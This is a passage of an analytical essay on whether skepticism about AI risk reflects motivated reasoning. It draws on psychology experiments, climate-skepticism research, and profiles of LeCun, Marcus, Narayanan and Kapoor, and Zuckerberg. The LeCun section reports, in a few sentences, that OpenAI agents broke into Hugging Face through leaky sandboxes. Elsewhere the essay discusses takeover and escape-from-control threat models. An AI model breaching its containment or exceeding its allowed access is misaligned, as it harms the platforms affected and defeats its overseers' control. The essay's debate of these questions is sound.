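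Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered two interpretations of their result. People may not need an excuse, because harming the climate is socially acceptable, or loyalty to a political group may influence climate beliefs much more than personal gain does. Both could apply to AI. Engineers who see nothing wrong with their work have no need to deny its dangers, and the "tribalism" that Russell suspected among AI researchers is a form of group loyalty, which this experiment didn't manipulate. The result doesn't contradict Campbell and Kay's, because wanting to excuse a selfish act and disliking a regulation are different motives.

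### Misreading the performance of AI

In Hemesath and Tepe (2025), *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, the experiments are about AI itself. Hemesath and Tepe measured Germans' attitudes to AI, then gave them a small table of results and asked which of two options had performed better. They preregistered both of their studies, meaning that they published their plans in advance. The first, with 1,692 people, was about applications for parking permits. One version of the table contained these numbers (the last column is added here):

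| Who processed the applications | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants, but a larger share of the AI's applicants are satisfied, so the AI performed better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the correct answer was that the clerks performed better. A comparison group saw the numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", so that their opinion of AI couldn't affect their reading. The second study, with 2,464 people, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

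Attitudes to AI strongly influenced people's answers. In the parking study, people whose attitudes strongly favored the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the comparison group, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern was similar for self-driving cars. For prisoners, unwelcome results lowered people's accuracy, but welcome ones didn't raise it.

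Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, which is closer to the motive that critics attribute to capability skeptics. These opinions had much less influence. They made no clear difference to how people read the parking results, and the evidence of an effect was weak for self-driving cars. People clearly did worse when the right answer conflicted with their view of regulation only for the predictions about prisoners, where the difference was up to 15 points.

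Attitudes may have influenced the answers through guessing rather than through a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Participants in the parking study chose the right answer 52 percent of the time, and chance would have given 50. Many of them evidently couldn't work out the shares or didn't try. Someone who has to guess, and who thinks computers usually handle paperwork badly, can reasonably guess that the clerks did better. The neutral labels can't rule this out, because people who saw "Municipality A" had no opinion to base a guess on. Hemesath and Tepe assigned the tables at random but not the attitudes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs.

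If feelings about AI distort people's view of its abilities, they may do so in the opposite direction from what critics of skeptics suspect. People who were less positive about AI were more likely to miss that it had done better, and people who were less negative about it were more likely to miss that it had done worse. Hemesath and Tepe's measure of negative attitudes included worrying about safety and finding AI sinister, so the same distortion would make some worried people underrate AI and some unworried people overrate it. That would weaken the link between capability skepticism and risk skepticism. The distortion would also fit the surveys in which the public expected less from AI than experts did and liked it less.

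### An experiment on capability forecasts

Reading a table about parking permits is a very different task from forecasting whether AI will stall. Researchers could test the charge more directly by showing all participants the same evidence of AI progress, varying only the stated political consequences of AI turning out to be very capable, and asking them to forecast AI capabilities.

Researchers would first ask participants whether they support stricter regulation of AI. Everyone would then see the same evidence, such as METR's plot of time horizons and the weaker results on open-ended work. A random third of participants would read that highly capable AI would lead to a strict licensing law, another third would read that it would lead to subsidies for AI companies, and the rest would read nothing about policy. To keep participants from treating the policy as a clue to the politics of whoever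 supplied the evidence, the researchers could draw the policy by lottery in front of them and explain that the supplier had no say in it.

A strict law might slow AI down, so someone who expects less progress by 2030 after hearing about the law could be reasoning well. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about a test that has already been run but whose results are still secret, for instance whether a new model's time horizon was above 40 hours. No future law can affect that result. Because the result would be available soon afterwards, the researchers could also pay people for accurate forecasts.

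The quantity to estimate is

effect = (O₁ − O₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

O₁ and O₀ are the average forecasts of people who oppose regulation, with and without reading about the licensing law, and S₁ and S₀ are the same averages for people who support regulation. Suppose opponents put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours at 40 percent if they have read about the law and 50 percent if they haven't, while supporters put it at 51 and 50 percent. The effect is then (40 − 50) − (51 − 50) = −11 percentage points. Subtracting the supporters' change removes any effect of the extra text that is the same for both groups.

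Participants should also estimate conditional risk, so that researchers can see which belief changes:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Opponents of regulation give lower capability forecasts when the law would follow, and supporters don't | Dislike of the remedy makes people expect less from AI, as critics of skeptics suspect |
| Supporters give higher forecasts when the law would follow, and opponents don't change | A wish for regulation makes people expect more from AI |
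| Both groups change by the same amount | Something in the text other than the motive affected the forecasts |
| Opponents' capability forecasts stay the same, but their conditional risks fall | Dislike of the remedy makes people see less danger in capable AI, and doubts about capability have another cause |
| Neither belief changes | This remedy has little or no effect on either belief |

Researchers could pay half of the participants for accuracy. If a difference between the groups remained among those paid, the participants would probably believe their own forecasts. If it vanished, the unpaid participants might have been using their forecasts to express an opinion about regulation, or the money might have made the paid participants think harder.

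A second version of the experiment could vary the danger instead of the remedy. Some participants would read that an AI at the stated level would be easy to control, and others that it might escape control. This changes R, the risk if progress is rapid, but gives a coherent person no reason to change p, the chance of rapid progress. The results would be harder to interpret because an AI that can escape control sounds more capable than one that can't. That impression might raise people's forecasts and hide any wishful thinking that lowered them.

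Either version would need a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 95 percent level, each of the four groups in the formula needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. Judging by the width of Stoetzer and Zimmermann's interval, the standard deviation of their participants' guesses was about 31 points. With the same spread, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 4,800 people, and a 2-point effect, which is more in line with what Voelkel and colleagues found, would take about 30,000. Asking for a forecast before mentioning the policy as well as afterwards would help. If the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, the researchers would need only 36 percent as many people, but some participants might stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

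LEAP has only 339 experts, so researchers would have to recruit mostly members of the public, few of whom have spent long thinking about AI. On Kunda's account, AI researchers' greater knowledge of the evidence would make it harder for them to believe what they like, but would also give them more material for justifying it.

Even a well-run experiment that found no effect would not rule out that some skeptics reason from a long-standing motive. A capability skeptic who has associated AI progress with regulation for ten years doesn't need a text to remind them of it. They would have the same motive whichever group they were assigned to, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

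## Trend, attribution and impact: the comparison with climate skepticism

A long-held motive may not show up in an experiment, but it may show in how a person's arguments change over time. Some critics think this has happened with climate change. They say that people who disliked cutting emissions first denied that the world was warming, then denied that humans were the cause, and finally denied that it would do much harm. These critics suspect that AI skeptics are making the same retreat. The climate data support this account less well than one might expect, and establishing it for AI would require evidence about individual people.

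### Rahmstorf's three types

Rahmstorf's *Die Klimaskeptiker* (2004) divides climate skeptics into three types. Trend skeptics deny that the world is warming. Attribution skeptics accept the warming but think it has natural causes. Impact skeptics think it is harmless or beneficial.

Rahmstorf, a German climate scientist, was describing different camps, not steps that one person goes through. SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf* quotes him as saying that their representatives "quarrel, sometimes ferociously, in internet forums". He did expect the trend skeptics to die out, calling them "a gradually vanishing breed". The climatologist Michael Mann described a clearer sequence of six "stages of denial", in which people concede one point and fall back on the next.

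### Doubts that go together

*Uncertain Climate* (Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the three types of doubt occur in the same people. Interviewers visited 1,822 people across Britain in early 2010 and asked about all three.

| | Think the climate is changing | Think it isn't | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change has mainly or entirely natural causes | 14% | 37% | 18% |
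| Its seriousness is exaggerated | 31% | 76% | 40% |
| Most scientists agree that humans are causing it | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| It is uncertain what the effects will be | 69% | 71% | 69% |

People who doubted the trend were much more likely to doubt the human cause and the harm. But the correlations between the main questions on trend, cause and exaggeration ranged from 0.26 to 0.45, so any one answer accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in another. Many people held only the mildest doubt. Among those who said the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated and had a definite view of the trend, about two thirds accepted that the climate is changing.

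Some of the answers are inconsistent. Of the people who said the climate isn't changing, 44 percent also said that climate change is at least partly caused by humans. They may have been answering the second question hypothetically, since it was worded as if the climate is changing.

Surveys of the British public as a whole show the opposite of a retreat. The share who said the climate wasn't changing, the group Rahmstorf had called a vanishing breed, rose from 4 percent in 2005 to 15 percent in 2010. Poortinga and colleagues mention an unusually harsh winter and a controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails as possible reasons. *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change* (2011) reports that the belief that claims about climate change are exaggerated doubled between 2003 and 2008, while general uncertainty hardly changed. These surveys didn't follow the same individuals, so some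 people may have retreated while others moved the other way.

Most of the skeptics didn't seem determined to defend a conclusion, either. Those who scored higher on skepticism reported weaker opinions and more mixed feelings, and Poortinga and colleagues concluded that most of them don't hold their views very firmly. Skepticism was more common among Conservative voters and people with traditional values, and less common among people with strong environmental values. The researchers thought this political basis might explain why the doubts go together. People with the same politics might share a dislike of environmental policy or trust the same sources.

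### What think tanks and blogs argued

A deliberate retreat is more plausible among professional skeptics than among members of the public. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) covers 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 skeptical blogs published between 1998 and 2020. A team sorted about 87,000 paragraphs by hand, and the researchers used these to train a model that sorted the millions of others. The five main categories were claims that warming isn't happening, that humans aren't causing it, that it isn't bad, that solutions won't work, and that climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

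The first three categories match Rahmstorf's types, and their combined share stayed stable or fell in recent years. If skeptics had been retreating from one type to the next, "it isn't bad" should have replaced "it isn't happening". Instead, the think tanks mostly criticized climate policies and attacked climate science and scientists. They gave these two subjects about equal attention in the early years, then shifted toward policy after 2008. The blogs mainly attacked the science and the scientists throughout, although their attacks on policy also grew.

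The timing suggests that the think tanks were responding to legislation rather than to losing the argument over the science. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, more than 40 percent of their claims were that climate policies do harm. An organization that mainly wants to stop regulation would behave like this, but so would one that sincerely thinks a bill is bad and comments while it is in the news. The think tanks had also criticized policy from the start, so this was not a new position adopted after an old one failed.

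Skeptical Science (2021), a website that rebuts climate myths, noted that the misleading arguments of the early 1990s were still circulating three decades later. On Twitter, attacks on people had become the main theme. Skeptical Science's *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X* describes an analysis of five million tweets from 2022, in which more than half of the skeptical claims attacked people or groups involved in climate issues.

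Where doubts do come in sequence, the order may come from the public debate. Campaign Strategy's *Sustaining Disbelief* describes a series of questions in climate policy: whether large-scale human-caused change was possible, whether it would matter, whether anyone could detect it, whether humans were the cause, and what to do. People who answer whichever question is current will seem to change their position each time the question changes.

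### The AI counterparts

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, has collected objections to that view. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts them into six groups, and a longer survey with the same main title (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) adds many quotations. The two papers include examples of all three of Rahmstorf's types.

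**AI is not really advancing.** As one example of this view, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell that compares talk of progress toward AGI to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". Another writer they quote saw no reason to expect the coming wave of technology to be "any different in pace and magnitude than past waves".

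A capability skeptic can accept all past progress in AI, because the belief that it will soon stall is a forecast. Climate skeptics have also claimed that a trend had ended. Rahmstorf (2008), in *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, quotes the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, who took seven years without a record temperature as statistical evidence that temperatures weren't rising. A few months without a better AI model would be similarly poor evidence of a plateau.

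Some skeptics argue that recent advances in AI are not real intelligence, or that the danger comes from people. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who accepts the "very real recent advances in a particular aspect of AI" but considers them far from the "sentient volitional intelligence" that people worry about. Yampolskiy also lists the objection that "malevolent use of AI is a human problem, not a computer problem".

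The comparison is weakest for attribution skepticism. The cause of global warming matters because cutting emissions would do little about a natural trend, but AI progress has no competing natural explanation. Whether a system is really intelligent also doesn't determine how much harm it can do, since a program that finds security flaws without understanding them can still shut down a hospital. And a climate skeptic who blames the sun is saying that people needn't change what they do, whereas someone who says that the danger of AI lies with its users has given a reason to regulate those users, and may be very worried about what they will do.

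Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote the claim that computers mastered tasks such as chess through "the exponential advance in brute force rather than general cognition". This is closer to attribution skepticism because it accepts the trend and offers a rival explanation. But if the explanation is right, progress should slow when computing power stops growing. The claim is therefore an argument for capability skepticism and belongs with doubts about the trend.

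**The effects will be mild or manageable.** In a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that AI would probably cause lesser disasters before it could cause extinction, and that people would presumably learn from them. Yampolskiy lists the simpler objection that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. He replies that computer viruses are already a crude form of hostile AI and that nobody can simply switch them off.

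Shah put the chance that things go well by default at about 90 percent. Few people would call the remaining 10 percent negligible, and Shah works on AI safety. Someone who argues that problems will be manageable is therefore not necessarily a risk skeptic.

The formula multiplies the chance of highly capable AI by the risk such AI would pose. Doubts about the trend lower the first number, and doubts about the impact lower the second. Doubts about whether AI is really intelligent affect the result only if they change one of these two numbers.

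Most of the 35 objections in Yampolskiy's catalogue don't depend on AI staying weak. By a rough count, only six deny that AI will become highly capable any time soon, including "Too Far", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Superintelligence is Impossible". The others mostly concern how dangerous capable AI would be, what else deserves attention, or whether safety research is useful. The catalogue doesn't measure how popular each objection is, and it predates ChatGPT.

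Yampolskiy's examples also include counterparts to the two kinds of claim that Coan and colleagues found most often. Some are objections to the remedies, such as the claims that safety work only slows research down or that nobody can ban AI. Others are attacks on the people who warn about AI risk, and Yampolskiy reprints a long list of insults, including "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". A comparison based only on Rahmstorf's types leaves out much of what climate skeptics argue and some of what AI skeptics argue.

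### Testing for a retreat

Only a person, or an organization with a consistent voice, can retreat from one position to another. To show that someone did, a critic needs a record of them basing their lack of concern on one claim, giving it up when the evidence went against it, and then adopting a new reason for being just as unconcerned. That would be evidence that the person keeps their conclusion whatever happens to the arguments for it.

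A change in what skeptics say as a group doesn't show that individual skeptics have switched arguments. Suppose that of 100 AI skeptics, 60 think AI isn't advancing, 20 think it isn't real intelligence, and 20 think its effects will be manageable. After new models come out, 45 of the first group accept that AI is advancing, become worried, and stop being skeptics. The share of skeptics who think the effects will be manageable then rises from 20 to 36 percent (20 of the remaining 55). To someone following the debate, skeptics would seem to have fallen back on a new argument, although nobody adopted it.

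A person may also have held several positions from the start. Someone can coherently believe that AI will probably stall and that, if it doesn't, we'll be able to control it. If AI keeps advancing, they can still hold the second belief, and they may have talked about it less only because the first seemed sufficient.

People can also appear to change their minds because they were asked different questions. Carbon Brief's *Poll appears to show growth in climate skepticism* describes a British poll in which answers to a direct question suggested that doubts about climate change were growing. When the same people chose among possible causes, only 2 percent said there was no such thing as climate change. Similarly, someone who tells one interviewer that AI is overhyped and another that it is controllable may have answered different questions without changing their mind.

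Asking about conditional risk makes a retreat easier to detect. Here are three imaginary people who all thought in 2023 that highly capable AI was unlikely, and who all changed their minds by 2026:

| | Chance of highly capable AI, 2023 and 2026 | Conditional risk, 2023 and 2026 | Total risk, 2023 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 5%, then 60% | 10%, then 10% | 0.5%, then 6% |
| Mei | 5%, then 60% | 1%, then 1% | 0.05%, then 0.6% |
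| Ivan | 5%, then 60% | 10%, then 0.8% | 0.5%, then 0.5% |

Rosa became more worried, as her earlier beliefs required. Mei still puts the total risk below 1 percent, but her estimate has risen twelvefold, and she always thought that capable AI would be fairly safe. Only Ivan retreated, lowering his estimate of the conditional risk by a factor of about 12 just as his capability forecast failed, which kept his total the same.

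Ivan may have had a good reason, such as new research that convinced him people can control these systems, or governments taking the danger more seriously than he expected. Some of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their own estimates for the second reason. If he can't point to any such news, a fixed conclusion is the more likely explanation.

A fixed conclusion doesn't have to come from wishful thinking. Ivan, for example, might trust colleagues who aren't worried. Such a conclusion can also be true. A mathematician who finds a hole in a proof will often look for another proof instead of giving up the theorem, which is sensible if there are other reasons to believe the theorem.

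The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study recorded such estimates in advance, but few people do, so the test will often be impossible to apply.

Worried people can fail the test too. Yampolskiy writes that an infinite number of pathways lead to dangerous AI, so for him ruling out any one of them should change little. But if someone names a single pathway as their main reason for worry, sees it ruled out, and then finds another without becoming less worried, they have done what Ivan did.

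### Doubt as a political tool

The comparison with climate also suggests a motive for skepticism, since companies that sell a risky product gain when the public doubts the risk. Yampolskiy points to the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and argues that AI researchers and executives have a similar conflict of interest because their careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development.

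Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) examined how far skepticism about AI had already become politicized. He separates intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicized skepticism, which has some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funding. GCRI's *October Newsletter* summarizes his finding as "small hints" of politicized skepticism about superintelligence, with potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect. This is a much weaker claim than that AI skeptics in general are repeating the tobacco companies' strategy.

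In one respect, AI companies have since done the opposite of what the tobacco comparison predicts. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He argues that large AI companies instead flood the public with talk of potential future risks. Like Yampolskiy, he alleges a motive, but one for advertising a danger rather than denying it. If commercial interest can explain both, knowing that someone has such an interest doesn't reveal which way it has biased them.

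Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about motives. In their introduction they say they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later they write that they can't comment in good faith on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, and they advise readers to consider the possibility on both sides. The later position is more defensible, because a catalogue of arguments contains little information about why people make them.

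### Settled science and disputed forecasts

One objection to the comparison is that global warming has been measured and AI catastrophe hasn't. Rahmstorf calls warming "a measured and well-established fact, not a theory". Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers all show it. The evidence that humans are causing it is nearly as strong. The amount of warming is roughly what physics predicts from the greenhouse gases people have added, while the sun's activity has had no upward trend since about 1940. Poortinga and colleagues cite a finding that 97 to 98 percent of climate researchers accept the main conclusions about human-caused climate change.

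AI researchers have no such agreement about catastrophe. In Severin Field's survey, 43 percent of the experts thought the catastrophic risks were overstated. The range of estimates is also far wider. Rahmstorf gives the classic range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a threefold difference. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned forecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 170 times the skeptics' figure.

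The contrast is weaker for the trend than for the harm. Past AI progress has been measured too, and anyone who says in 2026 that AI hasn't advanced is in much the same position as a climate trend skeptic. Climate science also has to forecast harm, and Poortinga and colleagues accept that the nature, scale and timing of that harm are legitimately uncertain.

Another objection is that climate change today and in 2100 are the same process, whereas present AI might never turn into anything like superintelligence. A reader, Eugene Norman, made this point in response to an argument comparing AI's present and future harms to those of climate change, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Norman was thinking of narrow AI, built for one kind of task. The objection is weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, but this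 progress doesn't guarantee that AI will reach any particular level.

A defender of the comparison can reply that it concerns the pattern of argument, not the strength of the evidence. This is true of the retreat test, which compares what Ivan says now only with what he said before. His numbers would need explaining whether the true risk was 0.01 percent or 50 percent.

But the reply doesn't justify treating the same change of position as equally suspicious in both debates. A climate skeptic who stops denying the warming and starts calling it harmless has swapped a claim that the evidence contradicts for one that most climate scientists reject. An AI skeptic who stops denying the progress and starts calling it controllable has also given up a refuted claim, but experts are divided on the new one, so someone who simply follows the evidence could easily make this change.

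### The word "denial"

People who call AI skeptics "deniers" take from the climate debate both the word and the conclusion that the skeptics are wrong. The word was contentious even in that debate. A book by Washington and Cook, reviewed on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2011), argues that denial is close to the opposite of skepticism and that calling deniers "skeptics" is Orwellian. A skeptic, in this sense, differs from a denier in being open to persuasion by evidence. Rahmstorf writes that he was one of many climatologists who doubted human-caused warming until the evidence convinced them.

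By that standard, whether someone is a denier depends on how they respond to evidence, so a critic has to establish this before using the word. Expressing doubt isn't enough. Persistent doubt about warming is itself a sign that someone isn't responding to the evidence, because that evidence is so strong, but experts disagree too much about AI catastrophe for doubt about it to be the same sign.

Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He calls denying the risks of existing AI systems "pure denialism", but thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead define a denialist as someone who dismisses the danger altogether, and a skeptic as someone who accepts that there is some risk but doubts its extent. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence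 at zero would be a skeptic under Yampolskiy's own distinction but a denialist under the one he draws with Ambartsoumean.

Yampolskiy also defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". His evidence for a consensus is mainly a set of open letters and the views of AI safety researchers, most of whom chose their field because they were worried about AI risk. Elsewhere he dismisses the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by arguing that scientific facts aren't decided by vote, but that argument applies equally to a consensus among safety researchers.

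He proposes education as the remedy because he thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. But in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, eight weeks of argument hardly changed the skeptics' estimates.

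## Judging a particular person's position

Survey averages are little help to a reader who wants to know whether one particular commentator is reasoning well. The reader has to go through what that person has said, and when. Five checks cover most of it:

1. Write down what the person expects of AI, when they said so, and when it should come true. "Language models will never be intelligent" can't fail on any particular date, but "language models won't do a lawyer's job by 2028" can.
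2. Look for their conditional risk. Few people give a number, so the reader may have to settle for an argument about how such AI would behave.
3. Compare how they treat welcome and unwelcome results. Someone who calls benchmarks meaningless when AI passes them shouldn't cite the ones it fails.
4. Find a forecast of theirs that failed, and see what happened to their view of the risk afterwards.
5. List the motives that would push them the other way. A critic who looks only for motives that fit the accusation will always find some.

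The best-known commentators fit the accusation less neatly than their critics suggest.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes a July talk in Paris in which he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", a different kind of AI meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

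LeCun's forecast is about one method, and it has no deadline. He doesn't expect AI in general to stall for good, since he is trying to build the kind that would succeed. If he is consistent, his lack of worry must therefore come mainly from believing that advanced AI would pose little risk if it were built.

Yann LeCun dismisses the risk of an AI takeover partly because he thinks engineers would have to build destructive drives in, an argument Russell was already answering in 2019. He gave other reasons in Seoul on October 12, 2026, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and take over. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The strongest version of his case is that engineers learned to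 make dangerous machines safe by improving them step by step, and that gradual progress in AI gives them time to do it again.

In the same talk, LeCun said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. This is a capability argument, and it applies only to current systems. Because he gave both kinds of reason, it is hard to know which one he relies on.

LeCun's response to a security breach in July 2026 is less convincing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed the people in charge, because the agents had done what they were asked and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But he also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and his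 case for safety depends on competent engineering. If leading companies can't build a secure sandbox, that is a reason for some concern even when the fault is entirely human.

LeCun was more consistent in his response to an AI success. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), whose title ironically uses a dismissive name for language models, reports that the computer-checked proof has 17.4 million lines. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that superintelligence was on its way. According to *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026), LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive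 is a funny sort of superintelligence.

LeCun's answer to Wang is fair if superintelligence means outdoing people at everything. He also hadn't changed his position to fit the news. More than five weeks before the proof, he had already said in Seoul that mathematics and software were exceptions to his claim that AI only reproduces what people know. Still, whether an AI can drive has little to do with whether it is dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face presumably couldn't drive.

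LeCun has an obvious financial motive to criticize language models. He raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, and he gains if investors come to see language models as a dead end. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun was raising that money while warning of a "big bubble explosion" at rival labs. This motive doesn't extend to the question of whether AI is dangerous, where his interests are mixed. Strict regulation could burden his own company, but it could also slow the competitors he hopes to overtake.

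### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, shows that someone can doubt the technology and still be alarmed by it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), he says that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks. He worries most about the power that OpenAI and Anthropic are accumulating, and writes that enabling them may turn out to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

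He rejects the specific fear that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, and only part of his argument concerns capability. He says that AI is not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. His main objection is that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would have to find a way to kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it could. He thinks that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work. He is therefore arguing that the risk of extinction would be low even if such a machine existed, and this argument would still stand if every forecast he has made about language models turned out to be wrong.

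The Riemann proof was an unwelcome result for a critic of language models like Marcus, but he called it "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he then gave reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a program that checks each step, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus also said he had predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on verification would help more with mathematics than with other subjects. That prediction counts in his favor, because he made it before he had this result to explain.

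Two other parts of his response are weaker. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and didn't generalize to much else. But Deep Blue was built only for chess, while the Claude models also write software and hold conversations. He also noted that Anthropic's stock had barely moved after hours, and suggested that the market understood the limits of the result. In the same article he wrote that AI isn't profitable enough to justify the massive investments in it, so he trusts investors' judgment only when it agrees with his. This is a small lapse of the kind the third check is meant to catch.

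Marcus also claims that each warning of extinction leads venture capitalists to invest billions more in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues examined the general form of this claim and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed caused the worry.

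A well-known critic of language models has a reputation to protect and would like to be proved right. But the same reputation could tempt him to exaggerate AI's harms, since his readers probably welcome bad news about AI.

### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products and getting people to use them each have their own speed limit. So AI could improve quickly and still change society slowly. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people still control it, and doing so makes up much of human work.

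Their forecast is therefore more about AI's effects than its capabilities. But they did reject the idea of a sudden "fast takeoff", and they called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

The essay gives no conditional risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median forecast leaves open how bad the worst outcomes are. If there were a 90 percent chance of slow, manageable change and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the median outcome would still be slow and manageable. Someone who cites the essay as proof that the risk of catastrophe is negligible is claiming more than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

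Narayanan and Kapoor did well on the third check, because they turned down support that someone who only wanted to win the argument would have accepted. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Some readers took this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told those readers that they might not quite understand it. The thesis is about how slowly people adopt technology, so a disappointing model doesn't confirm it.

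By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they announce a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They want early warning in case their own model of progress is wrong. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. That result fits their view, but they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which could produce the opposite result.

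They seem to have taken rapid progress more seriously as it continued, without switching to a new reason for dismissing the danger. A critic might call the move from "superintelligence is incoherent" to "we are watching for it" a retreat, but the reasons for their relative calm are the same in both essays: organizations change slowly, and society can make itself resilient. They made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in 2025, and in 2026 they called it the most neglected defense.

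Critics have still raised the question of motive. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people, "myself included", would like it to be true. This is a claim about the essay's readers, and its authors may not have had the same wish. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a newsletter named after their thesis and a book due in 2027, so abandoning the thesis would be awkward for them. But their new organization will attract more interest if AI proves transformative, and evidence of recursive self-improvement would make its measurements more important.

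### Mark Zuckerberg

People who expect extremely capable AI but play down its danger are a useful comparison, because they can't be using a low forecast as an excuse. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would be among the most important technologies in history and said he was surprised that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes the essay at length.

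Zuckerberg's best argument is that if people decide AI is too dangerous for general use, a few companies or governments will control it, which he considers a serious problem in its own right. He would rather give superintelligence to everyone, so that no one can dominate the rest. He also asks why anyone who expects AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it, which is a reasonable question to put to his competitors.

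But a balance of power between people only works if each person controls their own AI, and whether people can do that is the point in dispute. On November 22, Wang, who works for Zuckerberg, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of machines a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Wang also said that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. So Zuckerberg doesn't treat the risk as zero, but the published extracts contain no estimate of it.

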